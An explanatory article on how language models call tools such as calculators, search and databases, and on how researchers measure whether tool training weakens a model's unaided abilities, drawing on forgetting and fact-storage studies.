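# Tool use and the loss of unaided abilities in language models

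## How a language model calls a tool

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Their developers have connected them to tools, which are outside programs such as calculators, search engines, databases and code interpreters. On many tasks, a model gives far more correct answers with a tool than without one. It is less clear how tool training affects the model's own abilities, such as whether a model that learns to send its sums to a calculator gets worse at doing them alone. It is also less clear how the model behaves when the calculator is missing or returns a wrong number.

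### Prediction, weights and training

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then does one job. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

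$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is the text before it. To generate text, software picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The next prediction depends only on the text so far, called the context, and the model's weights.

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They hold whatever the model can recall or work out without outside help. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that correctly fills the gap in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom" with "pound". The model has no separate entry for this fact, which is stored implicitly across its weights. This makes it hard to find out what a model has stored and where, and a developer who wants room for more facts has to train a bigger network.

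Training has three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026), Yandex's technical report on an openly released model with 80 billion weights, gives 17.5 trillion tokens for the main part of this stage. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure on a much smaller set of example solutions, so that the model learns to answer like them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a problem instead of learning from examples. A checking program scores the outcome, and the algorithm makes the tokens of better attempts more probable and those of worse attempts less probable. Developers call the last two stages post-training.

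### One multiplication, with and without a calculator

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, offer 347 × 28 as a calculation that calls for a calculator and 2 + 2 as one that does not. With a calculator attached, the longer one goes like this:

1. The context contains the user's question and a short description of the calculator, including the form of input it takes.
2. The model predicts tokens as usual. After training, the likeliest continuation is a marker that opens a tool call, then the expression 347 * 28, then a marker that closes the call.
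3. Ordinary software running around the model detects the closing marker, stops the generation, copies out the expression and passes it to the calculator.
4. The calculator returns 9,716 as a piece of text.
5. The software pastes that text into the context, labelled as a tool result, and starts the model again. The model now predicts the next token from a context in which the answer already stands, so it only has to copy it.

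The weights stay the same throughout, and the model doesn't run the tool itself. It writes the call and uses the result. If it mistakenly writes 374 * 28, the calculator returns 10,472, which is the correct product but not the answer to the original problem.

The same loop can run many times in one answer. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which uses the loop for web-style search, the software limits the model to a fixed number of actions and stops early once the model writes a final answer. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a stock sentence stating that the action was incorrect, and the model continues generating.

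Without a calculator, the model has to produce the digits of 347 × 28 from its weights, and it matters a great deal whether it may write out intermediate steps. If it must answer at once, the first digit it writes is the 9 of 9,716. Since 300 × 28 is only 8,400, the model has to account for the rest of the product before it has written anything. If it may write steps, it still does all the arithmetic itself, but it can write 347 × 20 = 6,940, then 347 × 8 = 2,776, then the sum. Each intermediate result joins the context, and the next prediction can use it. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

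*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) compared these routes on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using Codex, an OpenAI model of the time. Codex solved 19.7% of the problems when it had to answer immediately, 65.6% when it wrote out steps first, and 72.0% when it wrote a short Python program that an interpreter then ran. The researchers suspected that these scores overstated the model's ability, since about half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. They replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 5.0% for immediate answers, 23.1% for written steps (20.1% in the paper's running text), and about 61% for programs.

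To find out why the written steps failed, the paper compared the model's reasoning on the small-number and large-number versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had the right plan but got the arithmetic wrong. The sample is small, but this explanation fits the scores. Arithmetic errors don't explain the eleven points that the programs lost, because Python calculates correctly with seven-digit numbers. Most likely Codex wrote some wrong programs. These results come from a 2022 model and don't show what current models can do unaided.

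### Retrieval and code execution

Retrieval follows the same steps with a collection of text in place of the calculator. The model writes a query, a search engine returns the passages that match it best, the software puts them into the context, and the model continues writing. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model partway through a sentence about the Brown Act sends that name to a Wikipedia search, gets back a line about the public's right to attend meetings of local legislative bodies in California, and uses it to finish the sentence. In a simpler arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches once with the user's question and supplies the passages before the model writes anything. A model that writes its own queries can read the results and search again.

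A calculator returns the answer, but a search engine returns text that may or may not contain it, and the model has to judge whether it does. The Alice AI Team's first synthetic training data for long documents consisted only of questions whose answers were in the supplied documents, and the resulting model relied on documents too heavily. When the team added irrelevant documents to factual questions, accuracy dropped by 30 to 40% relative to the same questions with no documents, so the model was missing questions it could otherwise answer from its weights. After training on examples that included irrelevant material, the relative drop was 10%.

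Code execution is the most general of the three. The model writes a program, an interpreter runs it in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems), and the printed output, or the error message if the program crashes, goes into the context. A program can multiply, but it can also search through cases. For example, to count the three-digit numbers that satisfy some condition, a model can write a loop that tests all 900 of them. When a model solves a problem by alternating written reasoning with calls like this, the method is called tool-integrated reasoning.

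### How training teaches the call

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They had a language model rewrite existing solutions to mathematics problems, replacing passages of hand calculation with code and the interpreter's output. They then fine-tuned their model on the rewritten solutions, which taught it the form of a call. During reinforcement learning, each attempt received a reward of +1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, with no separate reward for using code or for code that ran.

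Before this training, the model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from Alibaba) scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. With the interpreter available, it scored 40.9% after fine-tuning and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. A version fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning on text alone scored 40.0%. By the end of training, nearly 98% of the tool-trained model's answers contained code, and its average answer had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, which the researchers attribute mainly to code replacing long calculations. The 67.0% and 40.0% scores come from two separately trained models, one with an interpreter and one without, so the gap between them doesn't show how the tool-trained model would do without the interpreter.

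Jin and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, exclude the tool's output from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They do this to keep training stable, since the model did not write those tokens. In the multiplication above, training therefore adjusts the weights towards writing 347 * 28 inside a call and using the result, but not towards producing 9,716 without the tool. The procedure does not directly weaken the model's ability to multiply, but it does not exercise it either, and the mechanism alone does not show whether an ability fades without practice.

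Kumar and colleagues point out that when one reward covers a whole attempt, every tool call in a successful attempt is rewarded, including the unnecessary ones. If a model sends 2 + 2 to the calculator and gets the problem right, training encourages it to make that kind of call again.

### What offloading means

Offloading is having a tool do a task that the model could in principle do from its weights. Multiplying three-digit numbers and recalling a country's capital both qualify, because a large enough model can learn to do them. Looking up this morning's share price does not, since the price did not exist when the model was trained. *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, a 2026 paper on pretraining with retrieval, uses the term for moving facts from the parameters into an external memory. Offloading in these senses concerns the model's abilities, and whether people lose skills by relying on AI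 is a separate subject.

### History, 2020 to 2025

Early work focused on looking up facts. In 2020 Guu and colleagues at Google trained a model during pretraining to fetch useful Wikipedia passages while it learned to predict missing words. In 2021 Borgeaud and colleagues gave a model a database of two trillion tokens to consult. It matched OpenAI's GPT-3 on a standard collection of texts with one twenty-fifth as many parameters.

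In 2022, Gao and colleagues published a program-aided method for calculation that involved no training. A few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write its solution as a program. An interpreter ran the program once at the end, and its output was the answer, which was not returned to the model.

In 2023 Schick and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion weights to call five tools, including a calculator that handled the four basic operations and rounded to two decimal places. The model proposed places in ordinary text where a call might help. The researchers ran each call and kept it only if seeing the result made the following tokens easier to predict, by at least a set margin, than making no call or seeing the call without its result. This filter removed calls where the weights alone already predicted the text well, which a reward on the final answer does not do.

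Reinforcement learning became the main method in 2025, when Jin and colleagues applied it to search and Feng and colleagues applied it to code. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) skipped the fine-tuning stage and started from pretrained models. Its 7-billion-weight model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, 14 percentage points higher than a model given the same kind of training without a tool.

### Tool calls in pretraining

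By 2026 developers were moving tool use earlier in training. *MidTool* (2026) credits most of the recent progress to post-training and proposes teaching general tool use in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and post-training, using 20.3 billion tokens of mixed data. The corpus in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) has about 39 billion tokens from more than a million recorded sessions containing 30 million tool calls. As in the post-training work, the researchers train only on the model's side of each session. They found that also training on the tools' responses made the final results worse.

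Yandex's Alice AI Team adopted the same practice after first training a version of its model on difficult reasoning problems with no tool data. After fine-tuning, that version did substantially worse than a comparable Qwen model on most tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks through repeated tool calls. Adding recorded tool use during pretraining closed much of the gap and made the later reinforcement learning steadier. The recordings included about 7 billion tokens of sessions in simulated databases, where a model finds, creates, changes and deletes records, and about a billion tokens of searches on 10,000 questions that each took many steps to answer.

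In one of the team's tests, a smaller model with search easily beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. The team still thinks a model needs some facts in its weights, because a question that combines several facts may need several searches, each search adds delay and irrelevant text, and a model needs some knowledge of a field to write a good query. They measure factual knowledge with search switched off, and rely on search for rare facts and information that changes quickly.

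The simplest way to test whether tool training weakens a model's unaided abilities is to compare the trained model with the checkpoint saved just before that training began. If the pretraining data already contained tool calls, the checkpoint saved before post-training is not a clean baseline. Yandex published scores from before and after its final pretraining stage, which mixed worked reasoning with tool sessions. Over that stage, the score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems that the models answered in writing, rose from 86.6% to 91.1%. The reasoning examples could easily account for the whole gain, and might also hide a small loss caused by the tool sessions. Separating the two effects would require training the same model through the same stage without the tool sessions, then testing both versions without tools.

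## What it means for a model to lose a capacity

A model that does badly without its calculator may have got worse at arithmetic, or it may never have been good at it. It may also be able to do the sums but fail because of the test prompt. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the right scores and a suitable comparison model.

### Unaided loss and the reliance gap

A model's unaided score is its result on a test when it has no tool, and its aided score is its result on the same test with a working tool. A control model has the same architecture and data but no training in using the tool. With $U$ for an unaided score and $A$ for an aided one, two measures follow:

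$$\text{unaided loss} = U_{\text{control}} - U_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{reliance gap} = A_{\text{model}} - U_{\text{model}}$$

Unaided loss compares two models, both without tools. The reliance gap compares one model's scores with and without its tool. These invented scores show how the measures can come apart:

| | Unaided | Aided | Control, unaided | Unaided loss | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
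| Model A | 60 | 90 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Model B | 70 | 95 | 70 | 0 | 25 |

Model B drops 25 points when its tool goes away, but it is as good without tools as the control, so tool training cost it nothing. Model A's gap is only slightly larger, and a third of it is unaided loss. Adding and subtracting the control's score shows how the measures are related:

$$A_{\text{model}} - U_{\text{model}} = (A_{\text{model}} - U_{\text{control}}) + (U_{\text{control}} - U_{\text{model}})$$

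The reliance gap is the unaided loss plus the margin by which the model with its tool outscores the control without one. For Model A that is 10 + 20 = 30, and for Model B it is 0 + 25 = 25. A better search engine would raise a model's aided score and widen its gap without changing its weights, so a growing gap isn't evidence that a model is getting worse.

### Choosing the baseline

The size of the loss depends on the baseline. Suppose Model A scores 60 without tools after tool training, up from 58 just before it. The control scores 70, and the same developer's model from a year earlier scored 65. Model A has then lost 10 points relative to the control and 5 relative to last year's model, but gained 2 since tool training began.

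The control comes closest to isolating the effect of tool training, but the researcher has to decide what the control does while the other model learns to use the tool. If the control stops training, it ends up with less training overall. If it keeps practising in writing, it may improve, and the loss will include improvement the tool-trained model missed. That would explain how Model A could gain 2 points and still finish 10 points behind the control.

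Two models with the same architecture and data will also differ by chance if their training used different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) set a margin in advance for treating two models as equivalent, and found that models with identical histories but different seeds differed by more than that margin. A loss of a point or two between one pair of models therefore means little unless the researcher repeats the training with other seeds.

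Comparing against the starting checkpoint takes less work, since developers save checkpoints anyway, and it shows whether the model got worse in the ordinary sense. But other things the model learns in the same stage can hide a loss, as with Yandex's model, and the checkpoint may already have been trained on tool calls.

Last year's model is the weakest baseline. Comparing it with the newer model can't isolate the effect of tool training, because the two probably also differ in size, data and length of training, and the newer model may have seen the test questions in its training data. The comparison can still help a customer decide whether to upgrade.

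### Four kinds of loss

Sometimes a model never learned an ability because its training left it out. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) trained OPT models, an openly released family with up to 13 billion weights, to do arithmetic with or without a tool. To add 23 and 35, the tool-trained models learned to write the call ADD(23, 35), while the matched controls learned to write 58. The tool-trained models got no practice in producing the answer themselves, so whatever addition they can do alone comes from pretraining.

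Later training can also overwrite an ability a model has already learned. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model (2 million weights) on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding but keeping only the last three digits of the sum. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

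In other cases the model still has the ability but uses the tool anyway. A model might call a calculator for all of 100 simple sums, yet get 99 of them right without it. If the control also gets 99, the unaided loss is zero. A high rate of tool calls, such as the 98% of answers containing code that Feng and colleagues reported, doesn't show how many of the calls the model needed.

Finally, a model can fail to use an ability it still has because of a prompt or a habit. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models a set of hard competition-style mathematics problems, with and without offering them a Python interpreter. The smaller model scored 54.3% without the offer and 50.3% with it, although it called the interpreter only 0.07 times per answer on average. The larger one fell from 66.0% to 58.0% and made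 almost no calls. Both models had negative reliance gaps, but their weights were the same in both conditions, so neither had lost an ability. With 400 attempts, the four-point drop could be due to chance, but the eight-point drop is less likely to be.

A model can keep the habit of using a tool after losing access to it. When the same researchers fine-tuned the smaller model only on solutions that used code and then took the interpreter away, it wrote programs in its reasoning, made up their output, and often ran out of space before answering.

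### How to test for each

An ability can be tested only once its limits are specified. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds correctly only when the numbers fit into eight bits. Likewise, a claim that a model can multiply should specify the size of the numbers and whether the model may write out steps. Under the paper's definition, a model has an ability if a simple linear readout from any of its layers gives the right answer for every input in the specified range, so a model can have an ability that never shows in its output.

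A researcher who suspects a loss can proceed in this order:

1. Remove the tool and every mention of it from the prompt, then compare the unaided score with the control's. If the scores match, the ability is intact, and any heavy tool use is a matter of choice.
2. If the score is lower, change the prompt. It could ask for written steps, rule out code, or include a worked example. If the score recovers, the old prompt or a habit was to blame.
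3. If no prompt helps, retrain the model briefly on the task and give a model that never learned it the same retraining. If the tested model improves faster, some trace of the ability survived.

Failure at any of these steps is inconclusive. The researcher may not have found the right prompt. If the model learns the ability no faster than a model that never had it, the first model may never have had it either, or later training may have erased it completely. Only a score from an earlier checkpoint can show which explanation is right.

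### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks can lose old abilities suddenly while they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the early work, including a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that involve a one, such as 4 + 1, and then on the 17 that involve a two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learned two lists of word pairs in an earlier experiment forgot the first list much more gradually.

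French's explanation is that a network stores everything in one set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. The network learns the first set of sums by finding weights that give the right answers. Learning the second set changes those weights, and nothing in the training checks whether the first sums still come out right. Tool training could damage a model's ability to multiply in the same way, because it changes the shared weights without exercising that ability.

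A model may be less likely to lose an ability if it has learned a general procedure for it. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, repeated the addition experiment with a network that could learn the procedure for adding binary numbers. The network didn't forget the old sums, and training on new ones made it better at sums it had never seen. But its architecture suited that one task, and the result may not carry over to a general language model.

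Marek and colleagues prevented most forgetting by replay, which means mixing old material into the new training. Before each new task, they had a frozen copy of their small model generate examples of the earlier tasks, then trained the model on these alongside the new task. A similar method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights, which learned a hardware description language with almost no drop on tests of general knowledge.

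Replay works less well when a model is nearly full. The paper cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. The researchers pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, far more than it had room for. When they trained it further on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less pretraining improved its Spanish without getting worse at English.

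Huang and colleagues measured forgetting with a formula that compares a model with its own past. If $p_{t,k}$ is the accuracy on task $k$ after training on task $t$, forgetting after task $\tau$ is

$$f_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau-1}\sum_{k=1}^{\tau-1}\max_{t<\tau}\,\max\!\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-p_{\tau,k}}{p_{t,k}},\,0\right)$$

Forgetting can be measured as the largest proportional fall from a past score to the present one on each earlier task, averaged over the tasks. A fall from 70 to 60 counts as 14%, and a fall from 20 to 10 counts as 50%, though both are 10 points. By this measure, larger OPT models did not forget systematically less than smaller ones, and the models that learned to write tool calls forgot too. Marek and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models, but they compared models that had reached the same level in pretraining, and replay made more difference than size. Huang and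 colleagues also found that replay helped, particularly for the models with tools.

### How quickly forgotten abilities return

French's review distinguished losing an ability from losing access to it. Some early networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, but later work showed that this does not always happen. Experiments on language models have found both kinds of loss.

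Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model still had the facts, they retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so a model without the facts should score close to zero. This model scored nearly 100% when retrained after those 150 steps, and 96% even when retrained at the end of training on the new people. If anything, these figures understate the recovery, because the researchers counted only the first token of each answer before retraining but required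 the whole answer afterward.

The same test would be less convincing for multiplication, since practice on half of the problems can teach a model to solve the other half. The retraining step above therefore needs a comparison model that never had the skill.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in small models with artificial tasks. Fine-tuning usually left the old capability in place and added a small change on top, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or retraining briefly on the original data, often brought the old behaviour back.

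Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, looked at why this happens. In their small model, recall of old facts collapsed soon after training on new facts began, partly recovered with no further practice, and then slowly declined. They split the change in the model's output scores for an old fact $a$ after $t$ steps into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

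Here $z_a$ is the list of scores for the possible next tokens, $c(t)$ is the average change across old facts of the same type, and $v_a(t)$ is the change specific to that fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Most of the early damage was therefore a shift shared by all the old facts, which left the differences between them intact.

The next experiment used OLMo 2 1B, an openly released language model with about a billion weights. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed but recovered as training continued. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered by itself, but removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of it. This was only one pretrained model, but it shows that measuring unaided loss at the bottom of a collapse can overstate the lasting damage, so it's better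 to test several checkpoints.

Other experiments found much smaller benefits from having learned something before. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of invented facts, and trained a control on the same names and answers without the pairings between them. After both had trained on about 3,000 other facts, the model that had known the pairings relearned them faster in all three runs, with about 18% fewer updates than it took to learn entirely new facts. A version that had learned wrong answers to the same questions had no such advantage, so familiarity with the questions doesn't explain it. The model that had known the facts had only partly forgotten them and was still slightly ahead when retraining began, but Zhou found an advantage even after adjusting for this.

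Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, studied a more complete loss. They trained speech recognition models on German and then switched them to French, until their accuracy on German was about the same as when they received scrambled audio. When trained on German again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only ever learned French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English.

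These savings are modest compared with the near-complete recovery that Zheng and colleagues found, probably because the facts had survived in their model and retraining only had to restore its way of answering questions. Zhou and Plantinga and colleagues measured how fast the content itself came back. None of these experiments trained a model to use tools, so direct tests are still needed to show how quickly a skill would return after tool training.

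### Whether "loss" is the right word

It seems wrong to say that a model has lost an ability it never had. If the OPT models couldn't add 23 and 35 before they learned to write ADD(23, 35), they didn't forget how, and their unaided score didn't fall.

"Loss" still makes sense as a comparison between models. If a control with the same architecture and data can add and the tool-trained model can't, the difference is what the developer gave up by training the model to use a calculator. Why the model is bad at sums doesn't matter to a user whose calculator is offline, but it matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, because a new prompt may be enough to restore an ability that the old prompt disrupted, while a model that never learned to add needs the full amount of training.

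Given this objection, a positive unaided loss can show only that tool training left a model worse at arithmetic than it would otherwise have been. We can say that the model forgot something, or that its skills eroded, only if its unaided score also fell below that of its starting checkpoint.

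## Facts kept in a database instead of the weights

Factual recall is the clearest example of an ability that researchers have left out of a model on purpose, mainly because facts take up room in the model. In 2025 a group at Cornell University pretrained small language models to look up names, dates and places in a database, with little practice at recalling those facts themselves. The group also trained a control for each model and tested the models with the database switched off, so the published scores give both the unaided loss and the reliance gap.

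### What a fact costs to store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much room facts take up in a model's weights. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, treating each piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996. They chose nearly every value at random, so a model couldn't work out one fact from another, and they could calculate how much information each fact held. A birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so specifying one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The birth city (200 options), university (300), field of study (100) and employer (263) bring the total to about 47 bits per person. The city where the person works adds nothing, because it follows from the employer.

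Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on these biographies. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of weights. With enough training, the result was about 2 bits per weight for every size and architecture they tried, so storing one invented person takes roughly 23 weights. On this estimate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits. They believe that is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together, but the comparison depends on a rough guess about the information in 20 billion words.

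The models reached 2 bits per weight only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times. The capital of the United States could plausibly turn up that often in one pass through Wikipedia, but a minor footballer's birthday will not. With 100 exposures per fact, the models stored only 1 bit per weight. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, although putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the factor to 2. Rare facts therefore take many more weights to store than common ones, and most facts in an encyclopedia are rare, which is a reason to move them out of the weights.

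*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits alongside the 2-bit figure. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) is far more pessimistic, estimating that a model would need a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts. That estimate is a rough guide at best, because the largest model in the work had only half a billion weights, 2,000 times fewer. Whatever the exact capacity, facts share it with everything else a model learns. The nearly full model that Marek and colleagues trained could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

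### Why looking facts up avoids the limit

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) proved this limit in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, and also proved that it does not apply to a model with a database. Their setting has a set of names $N$, a set of attributes $A$ and, for each attribute $a$, a set of possible values $V_a$. A dataset assigns one value to every pair of name and attribute, so there are $\left(\prod_a |V_a|\right)^{|N|}$ possible datasets.

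A model with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings, and each setting produces one fixed list of answers. If some setting of the weights is to get every answer right for each possible dataset, there must be at least as many settings as datasets:

$$2^{bP} \ge \Big(\prod_{a \in A} |V_a|\Big)^{|N|}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the theorem:

$$P \ge \frac{|N|}{b} \sum_{a \in A} \log_2 |V_a|$$

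The number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts stored in them. In the paper's experiments, each invented person had a birthplace (7 options), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), or about 31 bits of information per person. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right that a weight holds about 2 bits in practice, storing these facts for 1,000 people takes at least 15,600 weights.

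Houliston and colleagues describe a network that uses a database to answer any such question with at most eight layers. It works out which attribute the user wants, writes the matching query, copies the person's name into it, and then copies the returned value into its answer. Copying a name takes the same machinery however many people the database holds, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of people. It does depend on the number of attributes, and can grow with the square of that number, because the network has to recognise each kind of question.

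The theorem about weights covers the worst case, in which any combination of values is possible. Real facts follow patterns, and a model that learns the patterns needs fewer bits. The theorem about lookup shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. It also assumes that questions follow fixed templates and that the database returns the right value whenever the query has the right form. The paper's 2026 listing at the ICLR conference had a bolder title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory for Large Language Models*, but the proof covers only lookups of this kind.

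The researchers then tested the theory by training tiny models, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights. Models that had to memorise needed about eight extra weights per fact to reach 95% recall. By that trend, 1,000 people take about 38,000 weights, more than twice the minimum above. Models with a database stopped needing more weights at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, they largely memorised them even though they could look them up, and on a new database they did worse than a model that always gives the same answer. They learned to write general queries only when there was more to memorise.

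Tool training had a different benefit for larger models, protecting abilities they already had. In slides for a 2026 talk also called *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Odonnat (2026) reports fine-tuning six openly released models, with 135 million to 8 billion weights, on up to 50,000 new facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, but learning to look them up did not. Learning to look them up also took far fewer training steps. These results apply to adding facts to a model that has already been trained.

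### The Cornell model, step by step

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, applied the idea to pretraining on real text. (A later version of the paper changes "Large" to "Limited" in the title.) Their system fetches single facts, each stored as an entity, a relation and a value, whereas earlier systems such as REALM and RETRO fetched whole passages.

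1. **Writing the first annotations.** OpenAI's GPT-4o went through a small set of passages and inserted a lookup before each specific fact. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the lookup goes just before the date and contains the entity "Napoleon", the relation "Birth Date" and the value.
2. **Removing bad lookups.** GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so some of its lookups depended on words that came later. A model generating text from left to right could never have produced them. The researchers lightly trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the annotations and discarded the 10% of lookups that it found least predictable.
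3. **Annotating the whole corpus.** A second Llama model, trained on the cleaned examples, inserted lookups throughout about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Collecting their contents gave a database of 54.6 million triples, covering 9.5 million entities.
4. **Pretraining with a masked loss.** The researchers trained new models from scratch on the annotated text, but left the returned values out of the loss.

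Written out, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in I} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $I$ includes every token except the returned values and the marker that closes each lookup. In the Napoleon example, training rewards the model for writing the query "Napoleon, Birth Date". It isn't rewarded for predicting the returned date. It is rewarded for the date that follows in the sentence itself, but by then the same date stands in the context, and copying it is enough. Jin and colleagues and Feng and colleagues masked tool outputs too, to keep reinforcement learning stable. Zhao and colleagues did it to discourage memorisation.

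When the finished model writes a query, software compares it with the stored triples and returns the value of the closest match. The match doesn't have to be exact, because the model words its relations freely and the database contains 8.5 million different relations. If nothing is similar enough, the software returns the word "unknown", and the models had no training in how to respond to that.

In one example from the paper, both models were asked for a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura. The control, with 382 million weights, described an album by a pop singer, while the lookup model of the same size wrote about a footballer born on 27 January 1997. But when the lookup model queried the year he joined a club, the database returned the club's name instead, and the model filled in "2013" itself.

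### Scores with and without the database

Zhao and colleagues trained four pairs of models. The control in each pair had the same architecture and was trained on the same Wikipedia text, but without the lookups. They tested all the models on FactScore, which measures the percentage of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports, and on T-REx, which measures the percentage of factual statements a model completes with the correct answer in its first five words.

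| Weights | FactScore: control | database off | database on | T-REx: control | database off | database on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 10.7 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 54.6 |
| 176 million | 10.1 | 11.3 | 30.6 | 46.3 | 34.9 | 54.1 |
| 355 million | 14.4 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 44.9 | 36.4 | 58.7 |
| 382 million | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 |

For the largest model, the unaided loss and the reliance gap on FactScore are

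$$14.0 - 12.8 = 1.2 \qquad 31.9 - 12.8 = 19.1$$

and on T-REx they are

$$52.0 - 38.5 = 13.5 \qquad 58.1 - 38.5 = 19.6$$

The gaps on FactScore and T-REx are nearly the same size. On FactScore, almost all of the gap comes from the database raising the model's score above the control's. On T-REx, about two thirds of it comes from the model scoring below the control without the database, and with the database the model scores only 6.1 points above the control.

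The most likely reason is that the lookup model can fall behind the control, which was trained without lookups, only on facts the control learned. FactScore tests full biographies, often of obscure people, and the control gets 86% of its claims wrong. It had learned very few of these facts, so leaving them out of the lookup model's weights made almost no difference. T-REx is easier for a small model. One of its items is "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ...", where the answer is "actor", and a model that has read a lot of Wikipedia can often recall or guess such a word. The control got more than half of such items right. The lookup model had much less practice at them because the annotations covered common facts as well as rare ones. GPT-4o was instructed to annotate every fact, and the worked example in its instructions includes a lookup for Beyoncé being American.

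The other three pairs support this explanation. On T-REx the lookup models scored 9.2, 11.4 and 8.5 points below their controls. On FactScore two of the three scored above their controls even with the database off, and the average loss across all four pairs is almost zero. The test has only 100 biographies, so differences of a few points could be chance. Zhao and colleagues write that the lookup models often score below the controls without a database, which is true of all four pairs on T-REx but only two on FactScore.

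The database-off scores may also understate what the weights contain. These models were trained to receive a value after every query, and its absence could disrupt answers they might otherwise get right. A different prompt, or a short retraining like the one Zheng and colleagues used, would show how much of the 13.5 points the model could recover. However, a check on the training process suggests that the weights never stored most of the missing facts. When the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors, models trained with the standard loss soon predicted the values well, while those trained with the masked loss still predicted them poorly at the end.

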